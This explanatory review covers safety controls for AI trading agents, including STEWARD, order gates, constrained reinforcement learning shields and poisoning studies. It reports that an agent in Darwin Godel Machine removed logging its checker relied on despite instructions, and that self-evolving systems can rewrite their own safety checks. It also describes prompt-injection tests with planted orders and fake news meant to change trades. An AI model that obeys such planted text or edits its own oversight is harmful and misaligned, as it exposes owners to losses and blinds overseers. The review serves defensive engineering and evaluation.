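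*SafeFinAgent* checks the meaning of messages between agents and applies compliance rules to each one, whereas many systems check only what enters and leaves the team. A detector trained on typical financial errors looks for invented figures, nonexistent regulations and out-of-date data. The framework also passes uncertainty and exposure limits along with the work. For example, if an analyst is unsure of an earnings estimate, that doubt should still be attached when the trader receives a summary.

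Its developers tested it with five language models on 1,847 scenarios in trading, compliance and financial advice. Fabricated financial claims fell by 67.3% and compliance violations by 71.8%, while the agents kept 94.2% of the performance they had without constraints. Simpler guardrails reduced performance by 23% to 41%, so the placement of the checks seems to matter a great deal. But the developers built the benchmark themselves, and they say that use in live, real-time systems needs further validation.

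Even if the 71.8% reduction is accurate, about 28 of every 100 violations remain. Message checks can therefore reduce the number of bad proposals, but an order gate still has to be the last barrier before the market. *SoK* (2026), a review of security for agents that buy and sell, likewise recommends an independent control layer between an agent's reasoning and its actions, and warns that this layer needs protection against bypass.

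### Teams that read false information

A team's structure can limit the harm from poisoned inputs, meaning false or manipulated material in what agents read. Sua and colleagues gave their agents false social media posts about Apple. The analysts of news and company financial accounts did not read the posts, so the agent that combined the analysts' reports offset part of the distortion. A single agent doing all the work shifted its forecasts further and lost more. Random noise did little harm, but a steady stream of false posts pointing the same way did a lot. The test covered one share over one month of 2021 and used GPT-4o mini, a small and old model, so the size of these effects may not carry over to current teams.

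*Poisoning Agentic Alpha* (Na, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared four team layouts across five assets in early 2026. Every layout resisted poisoning better than a single agent, but none was safe in all conditions. Majority voting could fail when the unaffected agents were split, because a single corrupted vote could then decide the outcome.

This study also includes the risk manager agent that attackers could almost always override. That agent also made the team's final decision, so no later check remained once it was compromised. For this reason, Na and colleagues do not blame the risk manager role itself. An owner can keep a later check by letting the risk agent advise or veto while separate code enforces the limits.

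In the same study, the share of changed decisions was a poor guide to the money lost. The attack that changed the most decisions typically had no effect on the portfolio's value, partly because a sell order does nothing when the portfolio holds no shares and cannot sell short. To estimate how much a compromised team could lose, an owner should therefore first check the largest position and loss that the order gate allows.

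## STEWARD: nine agents trading around a fixed set of rules

STEWARD is an AI trading team that can rewrite some of its own prompts but not the rules that check its orders. In *Governed Self-Evolution for Autonomous Investing*, Feng, Lau and colleagues (2026) ran its nine agents for 102 trading days on a paper account, which uses live prices but simulated money. The agents traded US shares and funds, and no person took part in individual trades. Unlike the seven academic releases that Wang and Saxena audited, STEWARD can send orders and enforces its limits in code. The limits held during the run. STEWARD lost 0.3% while chip stocks fell by 24.6%, but mainly because its agents had decided to sell those stocks weeks earlier, rather than because of the limits.

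### From four reports to one order

STEWARD can open positions only in its morning session. Four analyst agents start in parallel and cover news, company filings, economic data and share prices. Each returns a typed report, a form with named fields that accept only certain kinds of value. The technical analyst, for example, rates each share on a five-level scale. If the rating calls for a trade, the analyst must also give an entry price and a stop-loss price. Code rejects a stop-loss price on the wrong side of the entry price. Most agents must also fill in a field for each step of their reasoning, which prevents them from skipping steps but not from reasoning badly.

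The portfolio manager agent reads these reports together with a memory of past trades, recent decisions and earlier objections from the risk manager. It never sees the original headlines or filings. It names a share, a target of up to 20% of the account, a level of confidence and a condition that would prove the idea wrong, but it does not choose the number of shares.

Code decides how many shares to buy. Suppose the account holds $100,000 and the portfolio manager wants 15% of it in a company whose shares cost $100, with a stop at $94. The target alone would require 150 shares. But STEWARD also has a risk budget, which limits the planned loss on a position to 0.5% of the account, or $500 here. Each share would lose $6 at the stop, so the budget allows only 83 shares. Code takes the smaller number and buys $8,300 worth, or 8.3% of the account.

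If *w* is the target weight and *d* is the distance to the stop as a share of the price, the rule is:

position = min(*w*, 0.5% ÷ *d*)

A closer stop allows a larger position. With a stop 2% below the price, the budget would allow 25% of the account, so the position would be sized at the 15% target. An agent could get around the budget by setting stops too close. To prevent this, code widens any stop closer than one average true range, a measure of how far the share typically moves in a day. If neither agent supplies a stop, code places it two average true ranges below the entry price.

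Code also skips a purchase if the planned price is more than 5% from the market price, or if the possible gain has become too small relative to the planned loss. Say the technical analyst expects the share to reach $112. At $100, the possible gain is $12 and the planned loss is $6. If the price rises to $103 before the order goes out, both are $9. The ratio is 1, below the minimum of 1.2, so code skips the trade.

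Neither calculation guarantees a safe trade. If bad news comes overnight and the share opens at $80, the 83 shares lose $1,660, more than three times the budget. The gain-to-loss ratio also depends on a language model's $112 forecast. A more optimistic forecast would let a worse trade pass, even with correct arithmetic. The sizing rule is more reliable because it does not use the forecast.

### Checks before the order reaches the market

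A set of blocking rules then rejects any purchase that would break one of these limits:

| Limit | Value |
|---|---|
| One position | 20% of the account |
| One sector | 40% of the account |
| Net exposure | 90% of the account |
| Borrowing | None |
| Stop | Required for every purchase |
| Loss during the day | No more purchases after a 3% loss |

Net exposure is the value of holdings that gain when the market rises, minus the value of funds designed to gain when it falls. Because the limits apply to the whole account and a single agent proposes every position, STEWARD avoids the problem of four agents that each stay within a 10% limit but together hold 40% in chip makers.

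Sector labels can still hide a concentration. Nvidia counts as a technology company and Google's parent as a communications company, but their shares may fall together. Feng's documentation for the code (yebof, *quant-agent*) describes a further check for this. It warns when a purchase and the existing holdings that have moved closely with it would together exceed half the portfolio. The warning does not block the order, so the risk manager decides.

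The risk manager is a language model that can reject a plan, shrink it or change individual orders, but cannot approve an order that the rules have blocked. If it fails to return a valid answer, code rejects the plan. Any changes it makes go through the blocking rules again, according to yebof. Without that second check, the risk manager could accidentally raise an order above a limit after the order had passed the first check.

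During execution, STEWARD sells first, waits for those orders to fill and checks the day's loss again before it buys. As soon as a purchase fills, STEWARD places the stop with the broker, which can carry it out even if STEWARD's server fails. STEWARD runs two more sessions in the afternoon, in which it can only sell or adjust stops. Another language model, the position reviewer, makes those decisions.

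STEWARD also has its own circuit breaker, a feature missing from the descriptions of all fifteen designs in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*. Every 30 minutes, a program that calls no language model compares the account's current value with its value at the previous close. If the loss has reached 3%, the program cancels open purchases and sells everything. Xia and colleagues think the key engineering challenge is building overrides that agents cannot bypass and that do not delay orders too much. STEWARD's breaker takes about five seconds, while a typical morning session, which involves six agents, takes ten minutes.

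Half an hour between checks is still a long time, as Knight Capital's 45 minutes showed. An account that is down 2.9% at one check may be down far more than 3% at the next, so the 3% limit triggers selling but doesn't cap the loss. Selling everything in a falling market can also mean accepting poor prices, especially if many other teams have similar stops.

### Prompts the system can and cannot rewrite

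A system that learns from its results might learn to remove its own safeguards. In *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025), an agent that could rewrite its own code removed the logging that a checker relied on, although it had been told not to. In *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) call the general problem "optimizer-optimizee collapse", in which the process that improves a system can also change any safety check inside it. Adding a security scanner may not help. In one framework they tested, the scanner blocked only one of 40 attacks on the route the agent uses to update itself.

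STEWARD limits the changes an agent can propose. At the end of each quarter, an agent called the meta reflector reads 90 days of graded results and proposes up to three short additions to, or removals from, other agents' prompts. The proposal form's field for the agent concerned accepts only six names: the four analysts, the portfolio manager and the evening analyst, which reviews each day's trades. Code discards any proposal to change the prompts of the risk manager or the position reviewer as invalid, however good the argument for it sounds. Prompt changes also can't alter the sizing rule or the blocking rules, because these are ordinary code.

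Valid proposals go to a second program, the gate, which applies them only if they meet further conditions. It rejects proposals that contain words such as "never", "always" and "override", or that nearly copy earlier additions. The gate adds accepted text to a marked section and does not change the human-written instructions. It also logs every decision and saves each quarter's changes together, so the operators can undo them in one step. Self-editing is off by default in the public code, and yebof advises users to read at least one quarter's proposals before turning it on.

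The protection covers only this route and would fail if, for example, an agent could write files on the server. The agents can also influence later decisions more quickly, because the portfolio manager reads the evening analyst's last seven outlooks every morning and the gate does not check them. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) warn in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* that harmless information can become unsafe when a system stores it and reuses it more widely than intended. In STEWARD, a comment about one day's market can stay in the portfolio manager's input for a week. A prompt, not code, limits how far the previous evening's outlook may change position sizes. The blocking rules still apply, so a bad outlook can cause a bad trade but not one above the limits.

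The agents also cannot change the rules, but the operators did so during the run. They introduced the ban on borrowing on 19 April, 11 days in, and did not freeze the code and prompts until 16 July.

*AutoSpec* (2026) argues that rules written by experts should change along with the agent instead of staying fixed. Its method searches labelled records for safe actions that the rules blocked and unsafe ones that they missed, then proposes and tests corrections. This makes sense for a rule meant to recognize dangerous computer commands, but it suits a limit on losses less well, because trading records can show that a 20% cap blocked profitable trades but not how much money the owner can afford to lose.

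Other systems can modify themselves far more than STEWARD can. *Ouroboros* (Razzhigaev, Gritsaev and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that rewrites its own core program. Its longest public deployment recorded 1,085 such changes in 161 days. The spending cap and emergency stop sit outside the agent, but one setting lets it edit even protected files after a review by language models, which may share its blind spots. STEWARD is easier to protect because it can change only a few sentences, but it also learns little this way, and had applied one change by the end of its second quarter. *Agent libOS* (2026) also puts a fixed boundary beneath the parts an agent can change, and acknowledges that this does not prove the agent will reason safely.

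### Typed records and what they reveal

STEWARD stores each agent's answer in its typed form, along with the model used and, for 95% of the 1,632 calls, the complete input. Such records are unusual; Ren and colleagues found no study that recorded everything needed to reconstruct a single trading decision. Errors are hard to trace without good records. In one benchmark they cite, the best method identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of failed multi-agent runs but the decisive step in only 14.2%.

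Because the fields have fixed meanings, code can compare decisions with later prices. These comparisons were less favorable than the agents' own grades. The evening analyst judged 134 of 163 sales correct, but Feng and colleagues calculated that the positions that agents chose to sell, which had earned $800, would have gained another $19,900 by the end of the study if held. The analyst's forecasts of the next day's direction were right 37% of the time, while predicting a rise every day would have been right 54% of the time. Code put this hit rate into the evening analyst's next prompt, so the agent could not substitute a more favorable estimate of its own.

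Feng and colleagues conclude that the automatic stops made better exits than the agents did, because the positions sold by stops would have gained only another $700 by the end of the study. But the stops sold at worse moments when judged by returns 20 days after each sale. By then, the shares sold by stops had beaten the S&P 500 fund by an average of 4.06 percentage points, compared with 0.44 points for the shares that agents chose to sell.

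The records also let code check whether agents invented figures. In a sample of 750 answers containing 254,094 numbers, the code traced 99.9% of the numbers to the agents' inputs, prompts or own output fields, either directly or by calculation. Three looked like fabrications. The technical analyst produced most of the numbers checked, but the share traced was above 99% for every agent tested. This is good evidence that the agents used the data they received, but it cannot show that the reasons they gave produced their decisions.

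### How the system judged its two proposed changes

The researchers also use the stored inputs to test new instructions. They replay a recorded morning or evening with the old prompt and the new one, then compare the answers. They repeat the old prompt to measure how much the answers vary when the prompt stays the same.

The meta reflector made its first proposal at the end of June. It had traced 14 of 20 bad purchases to the portfolio manager buying despite an active warning in the news, and it proposed that such a warning should limit the size of the purchase. The gate withheld the proposal because it was 282 characters long and the limit was 200.

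That was a poor reason to reject a sensible idea, but replay suggests that adopting it would not have helped. On ten mornings with bad purchases, the portfolio manager still proposed ten of the shares in question under the old prompt. With the new instruction, it kept eight of those within one percentage point of their old size, and the total weight of the questionable purchases rose slightly, from 59.6% to 63.5%. The gate could not detect this because it checks the form of a change, not its effect.

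The second proposal came on 30 September, after the operators had raised the length limit to 300 characters. The meta reflector found that the evening analyst kept listing the same missed opportunities without acting on them. It proposed that any share missed on three or more evenings should be listed as a suggested action, with a decision to take it or wait and a reason for any delay. The gate applied this change.

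The instruction had a small effect in replay. On ten evenings when it should have applied, with two runs for each, the evening analyst used the prescribed form in 5 of 20 runs. It never did so with the old prompt or on the four control evenings. But it named no more of the recurring opportunities, 25 of 64 compared with 26 of 64 under the old prompt. The instruction asked it to act on a count of past evenings, which the analyst's input did not contain. Feng and colleagues therefore suggest running a replay test before the gate applies a change. The 56 calls in this test cost about $16.

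The 102-day run ended on 10 September, so it includes neither change. Its results show how the team traded with a memory that changed daily and prompts that only people had edited. They are not evidence that STEWARD trades safely after rewriting its own prompts. One small change to the evening analyst would have been a weak test of that even if the run had included it.

### The 102-day run

The portfolio gained 5.0% between 8 April and 10 September 2026, while a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies gained 12.4%. On average, only 56% of STEWARD's money was in the market, partly because 180 of its 492 orders expired or were cancelled before they filled. Despite this lower exposure, the portfolio's maximum drawdown was larger than the fund's, at 6.0% compared with 4.5%, although its daily swings were smaller.

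A simpler portfolio, with 56% in the S&P 500 fund and the rest in short-term government debt, would have done better on both counts, gaining 7.5% with a maximum drawdown of 2.5%. Five months in one rising market are little guide to long-term returns, and Feng and colleagues do not claim that STEWARD can beat the market. But the comparison also makes the run weak evidence that the agents control risk.

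The risk manager rejected 4 of 90 plans and made 146 edits to individual fields. The edits seem to have mattered more than the rejections. In a simulation that followed the portfolio manager's recorded targets, the edits and rejections together reduced annual volatility from 15.0% to 11.9%, while the return rose from 11.6% to 12.2%. The simulation assumes that every order fills, which was far from true in the real run. The circuit breaker never had to sell, so the run did not test it.

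Dividing the work among agents may have restrained trading as well. The researchers replayed 20 mornings with one model that received all the raw data and decided alone. It put 41% of the account into new positions each morning, compared with 19% for the team, and reversed its own recent decisions two and a half times as often. Its choices trailed the market by 1.35 percentage points over the next five days, while the team's showed no clear difference. The single model clearly traded more, but 20 mornings are too few to show which design earns more.

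### Planted instructions

To test resistance to prompt injection, the researchers added one of two hostile items to the recorded inputs from ten mornings. One was an instruction to put 45% of the account in a single share and sell everything else. The other was a headline that promised a 300% gain and reported that managers were disabling their stops. The news agent left both out of its report in all 20 tests. The researchers then placed these items, and a third that claimed to suspend the trading rules, directly in the portfolio manager's input. That agent followed none of them in 30 tests and explicitly refused in 23.

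Even if the portfolio manager had obeyed, code would have dropped the 45% order, because the manager's answer form accepts no target above 20%.

These results are encouraging, but the attacks were easy to recognize. The 30 tests also reused the same ten mornings, so they were not independent. Even with 30 independent tests, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 10%. None of the tests used a believable false story that contained no instruction. AutoRedTrader, an attack described by Ren and colleagues, generated fake financial news and refined it according to the agent's reactions. About 69% of the fake items reached the agent's decision, and 26.7% changed the trade. STEWARD checks that a reported event appears in its news sources, but that does not help when the source is false. Its position limits would cap the damage from such a story but would not prevent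 the trade.

### Who contained the fall in chip stocks

Between 22 June and 29 July, a fund of chip makers fell by 24.6%, while STEWARD lost 0.3%. The agents had sold their chip stocks in May, so there was no chip position for the limits to contain when the fall began. Feng and colleagues nevertheless credit the system with containing the fall.

The chip fund is also a poor comparison for a portfolio without chip stocks. The S&P 500 fund lost 2.0% in the same weeks. An investor with 56% of their money in that fund, matching STEWARD's average exposure over the whole run, would have lost about 1.1%. Compared with that investor, STEWARD avoided less than one percentage point of loss.

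In a separate test, the researchers applied the rules to prices from 2015 to 2026, replacing the agents with two simple ways of choosing ten shares each week. One picked shares at random and was repeated 50 times with different draws. The other, called momentum, picked the shares that had risen most over about six months. The table shows the maximum drawdown over the whole period and during the 2026 fall in chip stocks. For the random method, it shows the median of the 50 runs.

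| Shares chosen by | Rules applied | 2015–2026 | Chip-stock fall, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw | None | 37% | 8% |
| Random draw | All | 28% | 7% |
| Momentum | None | 61% | 46% |
| Momentum | Stops only | 61% | 51% |
| Momentum | All except the breaker | 60% | 39% |
| Momentum | All except stops | 36% | 27% |
| Momentum | All | 33% | 27% |
| S&P 500 fund | None | 34% | 3% |

The rules reduced the maximum drawdown in all 50 random versions, which is the best evidence for them in the study. Part of the effect comes from holding more cash. The versions without rules invested all their money, while those with rules invested at most 90%. That difference alone would reduce a 37% drawdown to about 33%. Average yearly growth also fell, from 17% to 14%, and the return relative to volatility hardly changed. For randomly chosen shares, the rules therefore did little more than a larger cash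 reserve could have done. They helped momentum portfolios more, improving the return relative to volatility as well as the drawdown.

During the fall in chip stocks, the momentum portfolio lost 27% even with every rule in place, more than the chip fund itself. Without the rules, it would have lost 46%. The rules limited the losses from some bad decisions, but the agents kept their own loss to 0.3% by selling in May. If they had kept buying the strongest recent performers, they would have lost far more, even with the rules. One fall is not enough to show whether the May sales were skilful or lucky. The agents were generally poor at choosing what to sell, since only 42% of the positions they chose to sell did worse than the market over the next 20 days.

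The stops contributed least. Used alone, they made the 2026 loss worse, and removing them from the full set changed nothing in that period. A likely reason is that the weekly selection could buy back a share that a stop had just sold, so the portfolio could take several losses on the same share as it fell.

The breaker contributed most. In this test, it sold at the end of any day with a loss of 3% or more and bought back the next morning, while the live version in STEWARD checks every 30 minutes and sells immediately. It is surprising that staying out of the market only overnight helped so much, and the benefit may not carry over to the live version. The test also used a list of companies from 2026, which favours companies that had done well by then. The differences in returns between the versions tested are therefore more meaningful than the returns themselves.

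### AgenticAITA's four checks

AgenticAITA, a smaller system for trading cryptocurrency contracts, also puts fixed checks in front of a language model. Letteri (2026), in *AGENTICAITA*, describes an analyst agent that proposes a trade, a risk manager and an executor. Before the risk manager's model runs, code requires that:

- the proposal is a bet on a rise or a fall
- the analyst's stated confidence is at least 0.60
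- the stop is no more than 2% from the entry price
- the position is no larger than $500

At these limits, a trade loses $10 if its stop works as planned. The confidence check adds little protection, because the analyst sets the confidence value itself. The stop check measures only distance, so it would accept a stop on the wrong side of the price, which STEWARD's code would reject.

Letteri tested the system for five days in April 2026 without sending real orders. In 157 runs, the analyst declined to trade 13 times and the fixed checks rejected 5 trades. The other 139 runs all led to simulated trades, so the risk manager's model rejected nothing that the checks had let through. The model could still change the size of a trade, and Letteri describes no second check after that step, so an increase above $500 might go unnoticed. STEWARD avoids this by sending the risk manager's changes back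 through the blocking rules.

The system lost $15.07 before trading costs on trades worth $26,079 in total, which is too small a sample to judge its returns. The analyst bet on rising prices in 90.4% of runs, during a week when bitcoin fell by about 15%. This reveals a gap in the limits, because all four checks apply to one trade at a time and none limits how much the system can bet in the same direction.

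## A trading team trained under constraints and checked before each action

STEWARD applies its rules to language models that were not trained to follow them. A trading agent can instead be trained on the limits and still have every order checked. *Safe and Compliant Cross-Market Trade Execution via Constrained RL and Zero-Knowledge Audits* (Borjigin and He, 2025) describes a system built this way to sell a large block of shares on two simulated exchanges. The system contains no language model, but it shows what training adds to an order gate and what training cannot replace.

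### Selling 100,000 shares in a day

The system has three agents, and only one of them learns. A planner splits the order evenly over the day's 390 minutes and suggests how much to sell on each exchange. Every minute, an execution agent decides how many shares to offer on each exchange and the lowest price to accept. A compliance agent passes that decision through a runtime shield, code that changes a forbidden action into an allowed one before it reaches the market.

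The agent may sell at most 10% of the volume on each exchange in any minute, and it may not accept a price more than about 0.5% below the best bid. If 4,000 shares trade on an exchange in a minute and the agent tries to sell 600 there, the shield cuts the order to 400. Another rule forbids self-matches, but the agent only sold during the test, so it could not have broken that rule.

The execution agent practised on 4,000 simulated days, in a market with about 1,100 other programmed traders.

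### Rewards, costs and the price of a breach

The execution agent learned by reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. A program acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts so that it chooses well-rewarded actions more often. Its rule for choosing actions is called a policy, written π. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward:

maximize *J*(π) = E[*r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₜ]

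*r*₁ to *r*ₜ are the rewards at each step, and E is the average over all the days the policy might face. In Borjigin and He's system, the reward falls as the agent's selling prices drop below the price at the start of the day.

Constrained reinforcement learning adds a cost at each step, such as the number of breaches of a limit, and a budget *d* for the total:

*C*(π) = E[*c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*ₜ] ≤ *d*

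A common way to solve this turns the budget into a price. Zheng, Singh and Mangharam (2026), in *SafeDiSTL*, give the version for a team with one shared cost. Training maximizes

*J*(π) − λ(*C*(π) − *d*)

where λ, the Lagrange multiplier, is the charge for each unit of cost. After each round, the program updates the charge:

new λ = max(0, λ + η(*C*(π) − *d*))

The step size η sets how fast λ, the charge per breach, changes. Suppose the budget is one breach a day, the policy averages three, λ is $50 and η is $10. The policy is two breaches over budget, so λ rises by $20 to $70, and a breach that earns $60 now loses $10 after the charge. If breaches later average less than one a day, λ falls. In *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), λ can still be adjusted after training, so an owner could make the same agents more cautious without retraining them.

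Borjigin and He instead used a fixed penalty of half a cent for each unit by which a proposed action broke a limit. The penalty applied even though the shield had corrected the action, which gave the agent a reason to stop proposing forbidden orders.

### Why a good average can hide a bad day

If a policy breaks a limit ten times on one day and never on the next nine, it averages one breach a day. It meets a budget of one breach a day on average, but the bad day could still ruin the account. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, raises the same problem for self-driving cars, where one unsafe manoeuvre can cause a crash.

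A budget of zero would solve this if training met it exactly, because the number of breaches cannot be negative and so averages zero only when there are none. Training usually only gets close. In *Internalizing Investment Mandates*, Yıldız, Chatterji and colleagues (2026) trained portfolio agents on six rules that change with the state of the market. For example, the agents had to hold at least 40% in shares in a rising market and at most 30% in a crisis. On test days from 2021 to 2026, agents trained only for returns broke a rule on 96% to 98% of days. A fixed penalty in the reward reduced this to 33.4%.

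A new training term, which directly raises the estimated probability of compliance, reduced the breach rate to 4.8%. Giving the term more weight did not clearly reduce it further. Breaches were most frequent when the limits mattered most, occurring on about 25% of crisis days. A simple program that looked up the current rules and fitted the portfolio to them never broke a rule, and it earned 58% over the period, compared with about 40% for the agents trained to comply. Yıldız and colleagues consider a runtime shield non-negotiable in production.

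A shield checks each action instead of an average. As in *BiasMix-Finance*, the replacement is the nearest allowed action, *a*\*, usually the one with the smallest squared distance from the proposed action *a*:

minimize ‖*a*\* − *a*‖² over all allowed actions *a*\*

With the shield in place, no executed action can break the limit on any day, however poor the policy is, provided that the shield measures the limited quantity correctly and some allowed action exists. Without the shield, this guarantee does not hold. *Lagrangian or Lyapunov?* (Jeong, Ko and Hong, 2026) therefore uses both methods for agents that run a wireless network. Learned penalties teach the agents to spread their energy use over time, and code removes any option that would exceed the energy budget.

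A shield can also enforce a budget for a whole day. Tomashevskiy sets the allowance for each step by dividing the remaining budget by the number of steps left. A trader who may spend $1,000 on price impact over 100 orders could spend up to $10 on the first. If the first 50 orders cost only $200, the allowance for the next rises to $16.

### What the shield cost

Borjigin and He compared their agent with four alternatives on 100 new simulated days. They measured cost as the gap between the starting price and the average price received, in basis points (hundredths of a percent).

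| Way of selling | Average cost | Standard deviation | Highest share of a minute's volume | Breaches per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, with shield | 2.15 | 1.8 | 9.8% | 0 |
| Learned, without shield | 2.05 | 2.5 | 15.3% | 1.7 |
| In proportion to market volume | 2.45 | 1.6 | 10.0% | 0 |
| Equal amounts each minute | 2.80 | 1.1 | 10.0% | 0 |
| Everything at once | 5.50 | 4.5 | about 100% | 0 |

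On shares worth $10 million, the shield would have cost the seller about $100, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. When Borjigin and He halved the number of market makers and random traders, the difference was still about 0.1 basis points. Tightening the cap from 10% to 5% of volume raised the shielded agent's cost to about 3.5 basis points, more than the cost of selling equal amounts each minute under the 10% cap.

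A standard deviation of 1.8 over 100 days implies a 95% margin of about ±0.35 around the average, but the paper's table gives ±0.10, so the printed margins and standard deviations cannot both be right. Borjigin and He also compared the methods day by day, which can detect smaller differences, and they report a clear advantage over both simple schedules. The row for selling everything at once also shows no breaches, although that method took about ten times the permitted share of volume, so the count is evidently wrong or leaves out the cap.

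The most informative test switched the shield off partway through a day. Soon afterwards, volume jumped on one exchange and the agent sold about 20% of that minute's volume, twice the limit. Despite thousands of days of penalties, the agent had not learned to stay within the limit without enforcement.

The design also includes a cryptographic proof, produced after trading, that the agent followed the rules. An auditor could check the proof without seeing the trades. The prototype only imitated this step.

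### Dividing 90 lots among three agents

Borjigin and He's shield caps each exchange separately. A team whose agents share one limit also needs a rule to decide whose order to cut. If three agents want to buy 50, 40 and 30 lots under a joint limit of 90, the gate has to cut 30 of the 120 lots requested.

With equal fixed shares, each agent may buy up to 30. Proportional cuts multiply every order by 90/120, or 0.75. The nearest allowed action is the one with the smallest total squared change. If *w* is the number of lots an agent wants and *x* the number it gets, the gate minimizes

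(*x*₁ − 50)² + (*x*₂ − 40)² + (*x*₃ − 30)², with *x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃ = 90

A Lagrange multiplier solves this too. Setting each derivative to zero gives 2(*x* − *w*) + λ = 0, so every agent loses the same number of lots, λ/2. The three cuts must add up to 30, so each agent loses 10.

The last column of the table is based on an assumed cost to the team of $1 per lost lot for the first agent, $2 for the second and $4 for the third.

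| Rule | Lots bought | Lots cut | Total squared change | Cost to the team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal fixed shares | 30, 30, 30 | 20, 10, 0 | 500 | $40.00 |
| Proportional cuts | 37.5, 30, 22.5 | 12.5, 10, 7.5 | 312.5 | $62.50 |
| Smallest squared change | 40, 30, 20 | 10, 10, 10 | 300 | $70.00 |

Fixed shares cut the first agent's order by 40% and leave the third's unchanged. Proportional cuts reduce every order by 25%, though the gate would have to round down to 37, 30 and 22 if the market traded only whole lots. Minimizing the squared change cuts the orders by 20%, 25% and 33%, so the smallest order loses the largest percentage. This method can also remove a small order entirely. If the agents wanted 50, 40 and 5 lots under a limit of 60, they would get 35, 25 and none.

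The nearest allowed action is the most expensive in this example because distance in lots doesn't account for what the trades are worth. The cheapest solution takes all 30 lots from the first agent and costs $30. But to find it, the gate would need the value of each trade, which agents competing for capacity may overstate.

Agents can also request more than they need. If the third agent asks for 60 lots instead of 30, it gets 36 under proportional cuts and 40 under the smallest squared change, at the expense of the other two. Fixed shares prevent this but can leave capacity unused. Borjigin and He suggest proportional cuts for a limit across exchanges, which is reasonable while one agent places all the orders. With several learning agents, this method would need something like the penalty Borjigin and He apply to the blocked part of each order, to discourage excessive requests.

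### Training agents to share a limit

A shared charge during training can produce the cheap division without asking any agent for its values. If every agent pays $1.50 for each lot above the team's limit of 90, only the first agent gains by cutting its order, and it keeps cutting until the team is within the limit.

Researchers have used such charges for several years. Zheng and colleagues describe two earlier methods for teams: MAPPO-Lagrangian, which uses a multiplier, and MACPO, which updates the agents one after another in small steps meant to keep the team within the safety limit. In trading, *Learning Multi-Agent Intention-Aware Communication for Optimal Multi-Order Execution in Finance* (2023) lets agents share what they intend to buy or sell and revise their plans over several rounds before acting. *M3FT* (2026) trains four agents that trade cryptocurrency contracts from one account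 and gives them all the same reward, based on the whole portfolio. During training, a central program evaluates each agent's choice together with the others' positions, but the agents trade without it.

Penalizing all agents equally can fail when the right response differs from agent to agent. Zheng and colleagues give the example of three robots carrying a load towards an obstacle. One should push sideways while the others keep going, but equal penalties make all three change course and leave them stuck. Their method calculates how strongly each robot's actions affected the violation and divides the penalty accordingly. This would not help with a joint position limit, because one lot adds the same amount to the total whichever agent buys it.

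Cao, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Bears the Burden?*, instead learn the division of the penalty that gives the agents the highest total reward. With *N* agents, agent *i* is penalized *N*λρᵢ for each unit of shared cost, where the shares ρᵢ add up to 1. In a test with three buildings under one cap on electricity, the two that tended to overcool received shares of 0.395 and 0.387, and the third received 0.218. Cooling less also made the first two more comfortable, so they could save electricity with little or no sacrifice.

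Total reward was higher than with equal charges in all four of Cao and colleagues' tasks, but the teams did not always stay within their budgets. With 400 agents managing warehouse stock, one cost averaged 21.30 million, above its budget of 20.35 million. The buildings averaged 28.73 kilowatt-hours above the electricity cap, just within their budget of 28.76, but the three training runs varied so much (standard deviation 7.48) that at least one must have exceeded it. An owner who trains a team only once could therefore get one that exceeds the budget, even if the average across runs does not.

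Shields can also cover several agents, and *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2021) is an early study of this. Computing one shield for a large team can take a very long time. In *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, Brorholt and Larsen (2024) split the team's safety rule into simpler rules for separate shields. This reduced the computation time from hours to seconds.

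Separate shields can forbid too much, however. Suppose a limit lets either of two agents buy, but not both. If each shield has to be safe whatever the other agent does, neither can buy. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) solves this with enforced promises. If one agent's shield guarantees that the agent will not buy, the other may. The program checks sets of promises in advance and learns which earns the most. A trading team with one owner rarely needs this, because a single gate can add up all the orders before sending any.

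### The guarantee covers only what the constraint measures

Borjigin and He's price rule compares each order with the current best bid. If a sale pushes the bid down by 0.5%, the next order's limit starts from the lower price, so twenty such sales would lower the price by about 9.5% without breaking the rule. The volume rule limits the agent to 10% of trading volume, which it estimates from recent trades. If 10,000 shares traded in the last minute, the shield allows the agent to sell 1,000, but if only 4,000 trade in the current minute, those 1,000 are 25% of the volume. Neither rule limits the owner's total loss. Borjigin and He also did not test a day when 10% of the volume was too little to finish the order. On such a day, the shield would leave the owner with unsold shares.

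Split orders can get past a check on single orders for the same reason, as Nandi, Bose and colleagues (2026) note in *TradeGauntlet*.

Following every rule can even require holding a bad portfolio. In Yıldız and colleagues' test, the program that never broke a rule took its limits from a statistical model that labelled the market each day as rising, falling or in crisis. The same labels determined what counted as a breach. If the model still labels the market as rising on the first day of a crash, the rules require at least 40% in shares, and selling below that level counts as a breach.

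In Tomashevskiy's driving tests, the shield checked the distance to other vehicles as a stand-in for collision risk. The average collision rate fell from 8.2% to 0.7%.

*FinRL-DeepSeek Risk-First Architecture Structural Constraints for LLM-Driven Trading Agents* (May 2026) combines a learned trader with a language model that reads financial news. The trader had ignored the model's warnings and followed price trends, so the new design penalizes dangerous holdings during training. It also filters out unreliable warnings and has a circuit breaker that forces the trader to sell. On Nasdaq shares, returns rose, but the maximum drawdown improved only from 58.37% to 56.09%. An account that peaked at $100,000 would have fallen to $43,910 instead of $41,630. Like STEWARD's breaker, this one triggers selling but doesn't cap the loss, and it would have given almost no protection to an owner who wanted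 to lose no more than a fifth of the account.

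## TradeGauntlet: testing order checks and surveillance on AI traders

A trading agent that never triggers a surveillance alert may be well behaved, or its order gate may have blocked every order that would have triggered one. TradeGauntlet, a simulated market published in November 2026, helps developers tell these cases apart. Nandi and colleagues used it to run two Claude models through 1,680 trading sessions, some with order gates and some without, and then used a search program to look for weaknesses the models had not exposed.

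### How the simulator works

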